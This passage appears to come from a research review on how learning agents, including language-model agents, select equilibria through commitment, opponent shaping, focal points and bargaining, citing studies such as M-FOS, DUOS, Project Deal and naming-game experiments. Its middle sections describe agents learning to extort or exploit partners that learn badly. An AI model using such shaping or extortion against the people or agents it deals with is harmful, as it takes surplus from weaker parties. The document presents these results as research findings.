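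The cap does little to protect the weaker party in a bargaining problem. In the three-contract game, the Stackelberg payoff of 36 is the most the row agent can get, so a column agent with no swap regret still ends up with about 1. The stronger guarantee protects a learner from a partner that manipulates it by changing its play, but not from one that keeps playing the same action.

### Missing information, hard planning and noise

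These results assume that the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that without this knowledge, no method secures the optimiser its Stackelberg payoff against every no-regret learner. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the optimiser uses, there is a no-regret algorithm against which it falls short of its Stackelberg payoff by a fixed amount per round in one of the games, even if it knows that the learner's payoffs are one of the two candidates. This is possible because the learner can make a few unprofitable replies and still have no regret, and those replies hide its payoffs.

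An optimiser can still succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues give methods for a learner that has two actions and whose payoff rises at every step, and for one that uses a known type of gradient method with known step sizes. The optimiser first experiments to estimate the learner's best replies, then commits to a strategy with a safety margin for estimation errors. Private payoffs therefore offer some protection, but less in a game like the three-contract one, where the row agent only needs to know that the column agent prefers a match to a mismatch. The column agent's best reply to contract 2 is then contract 2, whatever it pays.

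Planning is also hard for an optimiser that knows both agents' payoffs and the exact rule a mean-based learner follows. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of actions whose payoff is within a small fixed amount per round of the best possible. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.) Letting the optimiser randomise does not help.

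This result concerns the worst case, and small games like the one above can have simple plans that work well. An agent can still get the Stackelberg payoff, since standard methods compute the best fixed commitment efficiently. Greater computing power could therefore help an agent more with elaborate manipulation than with fixed commitment.

*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) tests mathematically whether random errors in a learner's feedback protect it by making it less predictable. It studies zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a no-regret learner already keeps the optimiser's total gain growing more slowly than the number of rounds. With exact feedback, the optimiser's gain under known methods grows like the square root of the number of rounds, reaching roughly 100 units of payoff after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after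 a million.

Under fairly general conditions, an optimiser can still gain at the same rate when the learner receives noisy feedback and its learning rate falls over time. The optimiser has to exploit the average reply that noise produces, or alternate its play and profit from the learner's adjustments, because a fixed strategy is no longer enough. A penalty taker might alternate in this way by switching sides while the goalkeeper reacts to past kicks. The theorems do not cover bargaining problems, where the possible gains are larger.

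### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns. The optimisers above plan these actions in advance. In machine learning, the term usually refers to algorithms that account for the other agent's learning while training their own agent. The first well-known example was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

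A simple learner changes its strategy in the direction that would raise its payoff if the other agent stayed the same. A LOLA agent instead asks what its payoff will be after the other agent's next update. Take the two-contract game from the section on independent learning, where x and y are the probabilities that the row and column agents name contract 0. Write V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs and η for the step size. A row agent that uses LOLA updates x as follows:

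x ← x + η [∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)]

The first term in the brackets is the simple learner's update. The second corrects for the column agent's learning. It multiplies how much a change in y affects the row agent by how much a change in x affects the column agent's next step.

Suppose both agents start at 50% and η is 0.025. The first term is −3.5, since the row agent prefers contract 1 against an even mix. The correction is 0.025 × (−3.5) × 80 = −7, so the row agent moves towards contract 1 three times as fast. By doing so, it removes the column agent's reason to name contract 0. Running the updates, with probabilities kept between 0 and 1, gives these outcomes:

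| Who uses LOLA | Outcome | Row agent | Column agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Contract 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Row agent only | Contract 1 | 12 | 20 |
| Column agent only | Contract 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Both | Mismatch | 0 | 0 |

When both agents use LOLA, the row agent ends up naming contract 1 and the column agent contract 0. Neither gives way because each updates as if the other were a simple learner about to give way.

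In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents' interests overlap more and LOLA did better. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, reports that independent learners kept defecting, while LOLA agents unexpectedly learned to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move.

### Extortion

LOLA needs a model of how the other agent learns, and it accounts only for its effect on that agent's next update. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which removes both limits by treating the other agent's whole learning process as a game. In each turn of this larger game, M-FOS chooses a strategy for the next episode, and the other agent then updates. Training rewards M-FOS for its total payoff over many such updates, so it can learn to give up payoff early to gain more later.

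In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS found a form of extortion that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described mathematically in 2012. In their extortion strategies, the extorter cooperates with a probability that depends on the outcome of the previous round. These probabilities make the extorter's average gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the other agent's, whatever the other agent does.

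With the earlier payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 otherwise), the following strategy gives the extorter three times the other agent's gain:

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other agent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the other agent always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extorter then averages 3.73 and the other agent 1.91, so their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91. The other agent cannot do better by defecting, because it lowers its own gain whenever it lowers the extorter's. A learner that only tries to raise its own payoff therefore tends towards full cooperation, where it gets a quarter of the combined gain.

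M-FOS went beyond a fixed strategy of this kind. Against a simple learner, it played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough, then switched repeatedly between near-extortion and plain defection. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. M-FOS averaged −0.51 against the simple learner. Against LOLA it averaged −0.73 while LOLA averaged −2.09, so LOLA would have done better by always defecting. Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each, close to full cooperation, after learning against each other in a special training scheme.

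### Shaping between language-model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS to language models. Two copies of a small open model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, played repeated games by producing a single letter for each move. One copy was a simple learner that saw the previous move and updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also saw a count of all past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour affected a changing partner. In the comparison runs, both copies were simple learners.

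| Game | Two simple learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Chicken is the clearest case of equilibrium selection. Without a shaper, each run ended at one of the two equilibria in which one agent swerves and the other goes straight, so either agent might come out ahead. With a shaper, the runs consistently ended at the equilibrium that favored the shaper. It did this by going straight more and more often early in training, which is close to simple commitment.

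The result in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is more extreme but is not an equilibrium, because the partner got 0.10 when always defecting would have given it at least 1. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner would have kept the shaper's average gain near zero in the long run. These two results therefore depend on partners that learned badly. Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same pattern whether the partner started out more or less cooperative. A simple learner given the shaper's extra information did not gain in the same way.

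Shaping benefited both agents in the stag hunt, where nine out of ten runs without a shaper ended with both hunting hare. Both also benefited in the last game, but there the researchers had changed the shaper's reward so that it was highest for mutual cooperation. The partner gained because of that change, and the same method left the partner almost nothing in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

The experiments used one small model and games with two actions, and the agents could not talk to each other. The results apply most directly to models that keep training on their interactions. An agent with fixed weights can still adapt to what appears in its prompt, but the experiments did not test whether a shaper can exploit this adaptation.

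### When several agents shape

An advantage over simple learners may disappear once shaping becomes common. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to search for an update rule, which they call DUOS. After each match, the rule changes an agent's strategy using the agent's own payoffs and what it observed in play, without needing the other agent's payoffs, strategy or learning rule.

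In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple learner facing DUOS came to cooperate in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16%. In a rerun where DUOS played its final strategy from the first match onwards, the simple learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. DUOS's advantage therefore came from the way its strategy changed over time.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93% of rounds, partly because of the training objective. When DUOS trained against itself, each copy received the average of both copies' payoffs, so neither had any reason to exploit the other. Agents from rival developers would not normally share rewards this way.

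The tournament in chicken shows what can happen without such training. M-FOS and a related method, SHAPER, had mostly learned to exploit simple learners by going straight. DUOS did not yield to them, so they mostly crashed when they played it. Of the seven entrants, M-FOS came last and SHAPER fifth, while the simple learner came second, ahead of DUOS. The ranking depends on which agents entered, and DUOS used a rule trained only on the prisoner's dilemma. But the ranking fits the LOLA calculation above, in which the row agent gained when it alone shaped and both agents lost everything when both shaped.

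Mutual shaping can help when agents want the same equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues studied Meta-MAPG, a method that extends LOLA's idea over several future updates, with all agents using it. They separated the correction for an agent's own future learning from the correction for its partners' learning, and trained 100 pairs of agents with each version:

| Corrections used | Runs that reached the stag equilibrium | Runs that reached cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
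|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 8% |
| Own learning only | 27% | 8% |
| Partners' learning only | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

Only the correction for partners' learning made a difference. Larger updates could not explain the effect, because ordinary learners with matched update sizes still reached the stag equilibrium from only 27% of starting points. A stronger correction raised the figure to 63%. The correction also changes where learning settles, so Shcherbinin and colleagues suggest removing it once the agents are inside the desired basin. Doing so did not measurably change the success rate in the stag hunt.

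Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that the correction enlarges a basin if it points towards that basin's equilibrium. They choose the target equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff, but this choice affects only which runs they count as successes, since the updates use each agent's own reward. In the stag hunt, every agent's correction points towards the stag equilibrium because every agent does best there. In a bargaining problem, the corrections point towards different equilibria, and the choice of target is part of the conflict. The researchers leave open how to choose between standards such as total payoff and fairness.

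Giving the shaper a more generous objective does not always solve this either. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered a shaper rewarded with the sum of both agents' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, which moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates while its partner defects. A neutral mediator could in principle steer both agents, but someone would still have to choose the outcome it steers them toward.

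### Choosing an agent's objective

A principal can also commit through the objective it gives its agent. Suppose the row agent's principal tells the agent that contracts 0 and 1 are worthless. The agent then has reason to name only contract 2, and a column agent that adapts will name it too. The principal gets 36 by misstating its preferences to its own agent. In the section on selection rules, a principal gained in a similar way when its agent bargained as if it were risk-neutral.

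Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan analysed this incentive in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022). In their model, users report their preferences to no-regret learning agents, which then play a game repeatedly on the users' behalf. The reports determine the outcome the agents reach, so choosing what to report is also a game between the users. Kolumbus and Nisan show that users generally have an incentive to misreport. In related work, they found this incentive even in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who bids directly in such an auction cannot gain by misstating their valuation.

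In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh raise the possibility that competition over agents' preferences destroys surplus. The three-contract game can illustrate this competition. Suppose two agents with honest objectives would settle on contract 1, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires, but each principal can instead make its agent value only that principal's favourite contract.

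| Payoffs (row, column) | Column's principal is honest | Column's agent values only contract 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Row's principal is honest | 12, 20 | 5, 60 |
| Row's agent values only contract 2 | 36, 1 | 0, 0 |

Honesty by both principals is not an equilibrium, because either can gain by misreporting. There are two equilibria in which one principal misreports and the other is honest, and each principal prefers the one in which it misreports. A principal that can fix its agent's objective first, and prove that it has done so, gets its favourite contract.

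If neither can move first, the principals may also randomise. In that equilibrium, the row agent's principal misreports 98% of the time and the column agent's principal 83% of the time. The agents then fail to agree in 81% of cases, and the principals average 6.2 and 1.5, compared with the 12 and 20 they would get with honest agents.

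## Focal points and conventions among language-model agents

Commitment and shaping work only if one agent finds out what another has done. Agents that choose at the same time, with no history and no chance to talk, can still reach the same equilibrium if it stands out to all of them. Such an equilibrium is called a focal point, a concept the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

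Suppose two people win a prize if they independently name the same number between 1 and 100. Every match wins the same prize, but *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) explains that people often choose 1, 50 or 100. These numbers stand out because they lie at the ends or near the middle of the range.

A language model has focal points even before it interacts with another agent. It produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and its training determines those probabilities. Even when several answers are equally good, one is usually more probable than the others. Two copies of a model can therefore choose the same answer without reasoning about each other. If a model picks one of five options 70% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other four, two copies match 51% of the time, compared with 20% if they chose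 at random.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) let agents name any letter of the English alphabet. The agents overwhelmingly started with A, and their populations consistently settled on it.

### Models compared with people

Aharon and colleagues describe salience as a function that scores how much each equilibrium stands out to an agent. The focal equilibrium is the one with the highest score. If two agents share a function and no equilibria tie for the highest score, they choose the same equilibrium. If two agents' functions peak at different equilibria, the agents have no common focal point.

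Researchers cannot observe S directly, so they measure how often choices match. The coordination index is the probability that two randomly selected members of a group made the same choice:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the size of the group and mⱼ is the number of members who chose option j. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised index. With five options, this is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and 5 if everyone chooses the same option.

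Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own 14 questions. The instructions were to pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or coordinate with a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in varying order. The table gives the average normalised index for people and for two families of models, with matches counted within each family.

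| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched each other's answers far more often when they tried to. The models' scores rose only a little when they tried, so most of the models' agreement came from habits they show even without a partner. When Aharon and colleagues pooled Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, whose habits differ, people were clearly better than the models at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions.

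Some of the Nottingham questions show how the habits differ:

| Options | Most common choice of people trying to match | Models' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually whichever came first |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979, the only prime number |
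| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Most often chocolate |

More reasoning did not help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B wrote longer justifications but often chose the first option on a randomly ordered list. A prompt that placed the model in Nottingham, with a partner from the same city, raised the index to human levels or above. However, it could also lead the model to base its choices on obscure local facts. For example, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year.

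Models with a high index among themselves may still fail to match people's answers. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-oss-120B with human answers under the "coordinate" instruction, the index was lower than for people alone, by 0.87 in Nottingham and 0.54 in Amsterdam. With the local prompt, the differences shrank to 0.49 in Nottingham and 0.09 in Amsterdam.

### When the focal point favours one side

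In these questions, partners who match receive equal payoffs. In the Bargaining Table, another game in the study, the focal point also affects how much each player gets. Two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the assigned player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

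One board has five discs, so it has 32 equilibria without randomisation, one for each way of dividing the discs. They range from blue getting everything to orange getting everything. An obvious focal point is to give each disc to the nearest player, which on this board gives each player 6. If we move one disc worth 3 from orange's side to blue's, the same rule gives blue 9 and orange 3. Orange still has no reason to contest the disc, because it loses nothing by agreeing and 0.6 by contesting. Blue gains because of where the disc lies, rather than through skill or a better outside option.

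Aharon and colleagues paired several kinds of blue player with the recorded choices of university students who had played orange. These are the average payoffs over ten boards:

| Blue player | Blue | Orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearest player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
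| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

GPT-oss behaved much like the program that follows the focal rule. The program that claimed every disc earned more, but only because the students' choices were fixed in advance. When two such programs played each other, each lost 20.8, as when both agents in the three-contract game commit to their favourite contracts.

Greater capability mostly benefited the models' human partners. The 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-oss both averaged 28.5 as blue, but the smaller model's partners averaged 18.8 and the larger model's averaged 32.0, because the larger model contested fewer discs. The larger model therefore received 47% of the total, compared with 60% for the smaller one. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff reduced their averages to 25.3 for the smaller model and 27.3 for the larger one.

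These averages combine all ten boards, so they do not show whether the models still follow the nearest-player rule when it gives them much less than half. A model that did would be easy to coordinate with, but it would also accept whatever share the layout gave it.

### Battle of the Sexes across developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In its version of the Battle of the Sexes, the first agent gets 10 and the second gets 7 if both choose option A. The payoffs are reversed if both choose option B, and both agents get nothing if they choose differently. A focal point at A would give the first agent 59% of their combined payoff.

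A transposed version swaps the payoffs, so that A favours the second agent. If models choose A only because of its name, the first agent gains in the original version and the second gains in the transposed one. Affonso also randomly varied the names and order of the options. These controls distinguish a preference for a label from a preference for one of the players. A real marketplace may have no such controls, and if its forms always list the seller's terms first, a habit of choosing the first option favours sellers.

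The coordination games also included two stag hunts. In the standard one, hunting stag is the better choice only if the other agent does so more than two thirds of the time. In the riskier one, the threshold is three quarters. The other two games were matching pennies and a game in which agents had to find a salient option without communicating.

Coordination rates were between 62% and 85% for all 25 models and did not differ systematically between developers. But in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was the best predictor of its cooperation rate.

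The narrow range may hide differences that matter for equilibrium selection. Each rate averages over several games, including matching pennies, where agents that play the equilibrium match only half the time. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. A model can match an opponent that always chooses A by giving way. The rate also counts a match on either option as a success, so it does not show which agent got the 10. Affonso also defined a measure of how often a model chooses the option it prefers and published the data, so other researchers could check this.

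### The language of the prompt

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents play the Battle of the Sexes in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with the same payoffs in each language. Native speakers checked the translations. Both agents in a pair ran the same model, either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick, and played one round or ten. In half the conditions, each agent sent one message before every choice.

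The effect of these messages depended on the language. Llama 4 agents earned at least as much with messages as without them in Vietnamese, but often did slightly better without them in English and Arabic. GPT-4o agents began the ten-round games almost completely mismatched. They reached moderate agreement by the end without messages, but improved only slightly with them. Messages therefore do not guarantee better coordination, perhaps because both agents can change their plans in response to the same exchange.

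The evidence for particular language effects is weak, because Buscemi and colleagues ran each configuration only ten times and the confidence intervals are wide. They also report the agents' combined reward, which is 17 at either equilibrium, so a change in that total shows that the agents matched more or less often, but not whether they moved from one agent's favourite to the other's. Aharon and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a prompt can change which option models choose. When told to choose the option most unlike the others, models almost always picked Ontario from the five places above, the only one outside the United States.

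### The naming game

Focal points can also develop through interaction. In the main experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. Each interaction paired two agents at random, and each agent named one letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions, including both letters named and the points it received. The prompt did not mention a wider population, and it listed the letters in a new random order each time.

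Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Populations of each model settled on a single letter, although agents were rewarded only for agreeing within each pair. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter.

Some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites varied between models. This happened for Llama-2 and Claude even though agents with no history showed no statistically significant preference among the ten letters. Those two results come from only 20 and 27 runs, but the pattern also appeared in all four models when agents had just two letters to choose from.

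A Llama-3.1 agent choosing between the letters Q and M starts with M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. After its first interaction, it almost always repeats its letter if it matched its partner and switches if it did not. A preference for one letter appears in the third interaction. The table shows what the agent does after four kinds of history, and after the same histories with the two letters swapped.

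| History of the first two interactions | Chance of naming M | With the letters swapped, chance of naming Q |
|---|---|---|
| Named M, then Q, and failed to match both times | 85% | 45% |
| Matched on Q, then named Q and met M | 94% | 84% |
| Named Q and met M, then matched on M | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The two columns would be equal if the agent treated the letters alike. Every difference between them favours M, and the largest occurs when the agent has failed twice. The agent names M 56% of the time, averaged over all eight histories. Its later partners therefore meet M more often and name it more often themselves, until the whole population uses it.

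Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because tests of isolated agents with empty histories do not detect it. However, each agent's responses contain the asymmetry, so a developer could find it without running a population, by giving a single agent matching pairs of invented histories like those in the table.

### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a small group could overturn a convention. They started with a population that had long agreed on one of the two letters and added agents that always named the other. The added agents deviated in every interaction, whereas deviations in the stochastic models of conventions described earlier came from errors or from members who stood to gain.

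The letter that tended to win from a fresh start was also harder to displace. The size of the group needed varied enormously between models:

- In Llama-3-70B populations, 2% was enough in one case, or one agent in a population of 48.
- In Llama-2 populations, the figure was as high as 67%, or 16 agents out of 24, which is no longer a minority.
- Llama-3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

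For comparison, Flint Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25%. The language models date from 2023 and 2024, so their thresholds are a poor guide to how newer models behave. They do show that influence over a convention depends on the convention's strength as well as the number of agents trying to change it. A principal that controls one stubborn agent may move a whole population if the convention is weak, but even a large bloc may fail to change a strong one.

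### The data-leakage objection

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the experiment may not show a convention emerging. They argued that a model may instead recognise a coordination game from its training data and reproduce the outcome described there. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a choice after a success, and predicted rapid convergence. They also argued that consensus is trivial if agents keep the name on which they last matched.

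Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that the models interpreted the game as having only two players. Every model they asked gave this answer in all five repetitions. Sticking with the first name that succeeds works for two players, but in a population it can lead different pairs to settle on different names.

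After one interaction, Llama-3.1 agents nearly always repeated their name if it had matched their partner's and adopted their partner's name if it had not. If every agent always followed this rule, two mismatched agents would swap names, and the number of agents using each name would never change. The population can reach consensus only because agents respond differently once they have longer histories.

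Flint Ashery and colleagues also point to the experiments with committed minorities, in which populations changed their established name. An agent following a memorised script would have kept it. Llama-3.1's spontaneous switches are hard to explain this way too, since abandoning a successful convention is not the textbook move.

The reply makes it unlikely that the models were only repeating a known result, but their preferences could still come from training. The payoffs for Q and M are the same and the order is random, so the preference for one over the other must come from how the model processes the two letters. A preference of this kind learned in training matters more for equilibrium selection than recall of a known result, because a model can be biased towards one outcome of a game without recognising the game.

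### Whose conventions prevail

The experiments show that language models choose non-randomly among equivalent options, and that the favoured options differ between models. They do not directly test whether the resulting conventions serve the groups best represented in the training data, or the developer with the most deployed agents. In the naming game, both letters give every agent the same payoff, and each population contained copies of only one model.

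The Nottingham questions offer some indirect evidence on training data, and it does not fit the first idea well. English-speaking people are presumably well represented in that data, yet the models often missed the options that stood out to people in an English city. They instead chose options such as the first item on a list or a prime number, which do not obviously belong to any other group's culture. A convention based on list order would benefit whoever writes the list.

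The idea about developers has a plausible mechanism. Suppose 80% of agents come from one developer and use one name, while the rest come from another and use a different name. Under the naming game's payoffs, the larger developer's agents average 70 points per interaction and the smaller developer's average −20, so the smaller developer's agents have much more reason to switch. But if they do, everyone averages 100, and the larger developer keeps an advantage only if the convention's terms favour its users. The committed minorities are evidence against the idea, since a few agents that never switch can sometimes get everyone else to switch.

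A direct test would mix agents from two models that favour different names. One name would give the first model's agents 10 and the second's 7, and the other name would do the reverse. Researchers could then vary each model's share of the population and swap the payoffs between the names. If the number of deployed agents matters, a model's agents should get the 10 more often as their share grows, whichever name gives it. If salience decides the outcome instead, the population should keep settling on the same name after the swap, even though that name now gives the 10 to the other model's agents.

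## Bargaining between language-model agents of unequal capability

In the games described so far, agents mostly chose from a short list of actions. Language models can also haggle in ordinary language, and companies have begun to use them for this. Walmart, for example, has deployed agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. If both sides of a sale use an agent, the side with the more capable one may get a better price.

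### Why any price in the range can be an equilibrium

Suppose a seller would accept no less than $30 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay no more than $80. Any price in between benefits both, and the surplus is $50. If the seller's agent refuses anything below $65 and the buyer's agent refuses anything above $65, they trade at $65. This is an equilibrium because neither agent can gain by changing its limit alone. Holding out for a better price would lose the sale, and accepting a worse one would bring no benefit.

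The same argument holds for every other price from $30 to $80. At $65 the seller gets 70% of the surplus, and at $40 it gets 20%. No sale is also an equilibrium, because if the seller insists on more than $80 and the buyer on less than $30, neither can gain by changing its position alone. Negotiation therefore determines both whether there is a deal and how the surplus is divided.

Real negotiators exchange several offers and usually do not know each other's limits. A capable agent may open further from its own limit, concede more slowly or guess the other side's limit more accurately. A less capable agent may reveal its limit or make arithmetic errors.

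### Project Deal

The cleanest test of capability comes from *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025 with 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned each employee's answers into instructions for an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack for a week without consulting the employees.

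The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the runs differed. They later exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

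In the mixed runs, people were assigned models at random, so those with better goods or more generous limits were no more likely to have the better agent. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
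| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The two price estimates rely on 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each effect is 12% to 13% of the mean price. In a narrower comparison of 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through each model, the seller's estimated gain from Opus was $3.64.

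Some individual gaps were much larger. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while Haiku listed it at $40 and came down to $35. One participant's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

In this market, then, the selection favoured the more capable agents. The dollar amounts do not show how large their advantage was relative to the surplus. For example, $2.68 is 27% of the surplus if the buyer would have paid up to $10 more than the seller's minimum, but 9% if the buyer would have paid up to $30 more.

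Part of the gain may also have come from finding better partners. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own partners. The company warns that its price estimates may be too high if Opus found better opportunities. An agent that attracts a buyer who values the ruby more gets a higher price without taking a larger share from anyone.

Anthropic published an appendix with the data, methods and full regression results, so others can check the estimates. The sample is a limitation because the participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot and notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. All the agents also came from one developer.

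### When the seller's model matters more

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) compared a wider range of models in simulated sales of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series played both roles in every pairing. The experiment used 50 products and allowed up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

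The main measure was the price reduction rate, the percentage discount from the retail price, which buyers want high and sellers want low. The same rate can give the buyer different shares of the surplus, depending on the wholesale cost. A 5% discount gives the buyer half of the seller's margin if the wholesale cost is 90% of the retail price, but a tenth if the cost is 50%.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall and the much older GPT-3.5 was the weakest. The seller's model made more difference than the buyer's. The best and worst buyers got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but the discounts GPT-3.5 got as a buyer differed by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller.

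Zhu and colleagues also calculated how much a mismatch changes the price, using 39 negotiations that every pairing in this comparison had completed. The baseline was a sale between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the buyer with one of three weaker models raised the price by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller with one of them lowered it by 7% to 14%. The second effect is a fall in price, although they describe it as a loss of profit. The loss of profit is proportionally larger because the seller's cost stays the same. If an item costs the seller $80 and a strong agent would sell it for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

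The asymmetry may arise because both agents start from the retail price. The outcome then depends mainly on how far the seller lowers the price, and a weak seller can give away its whole margin.

An agent's total profit depends on how many sales it completes as well as the price it gets. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but completed few sales, whereas GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models completed many with little profit on each. GPT-4.1 did well on both measures and earned 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5. Comparing prices alone would overrate an agent that refuses to concede.

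The clearest evidence that capability mattered comes from six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger models tended to get bigger discounts as buyers and give smaller ones as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. Differences in developers' training methods are less likely to explain this pattern than to explain the gap between o3 and GPT-3.5, because the Qwen2.5 models come from one family.

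Weak agents sometimes agreed to deals that were worse than no deal. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The prices in these deals fall outside the range of equilibrium prices.

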